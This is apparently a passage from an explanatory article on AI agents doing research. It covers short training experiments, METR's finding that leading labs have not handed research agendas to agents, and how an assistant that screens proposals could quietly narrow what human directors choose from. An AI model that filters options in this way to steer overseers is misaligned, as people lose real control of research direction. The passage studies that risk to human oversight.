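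The approach depends on short experiments. Each method in the main study trained for about 30 minutes on one chip. If each had taken a week, testing 150 of them five at a time would have taken 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. For those cases they propose training models to forecast which experiments are worth running, so even supporters of short experiments expect to need something like taste eventually.

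### Can people keep the choice of direction?

People could let agents run the experiments but choose the research direction themselves. Leading AI companies seem to work this way for now. According to Kanke, METR's 2026 assessment of four of them found no sign that any had left its research agenda or budget to agents, though this doesn't prove that none has. The finding is consistent with the nine-agent project, in which proposing directions was the only meaningful role left to people, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research.

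This division of labor makes sense while people are better at choosing, as they seemed to be on the clear-cut pairs of safety proposals in Baig and colleagues' test.

But people who keep the final choice can still lose much of their control if an assistant decides which options they see. Suppose the lenient judge from the earlier example screens the 100 proposals and shows a research director five of the 81 it approved, picked at random. There is a 55% chance that none of the five is worth running, so even a director with perfect judgment would often have nothing good to choose. With the selective judge, that chance is 13%.

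The problem is likely to grow as agents do more of the work. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to end up acting like a funding body, setting broad priorities and evaluating what the agents produce. If there is too much to read, people may ask an agent to pick out the most important papers, and would then rely on its judgment about what matters. This could happen in a lab where people still approve every agenda and budget, so METR's finding doesn't show how much agents already influence what those people choose.
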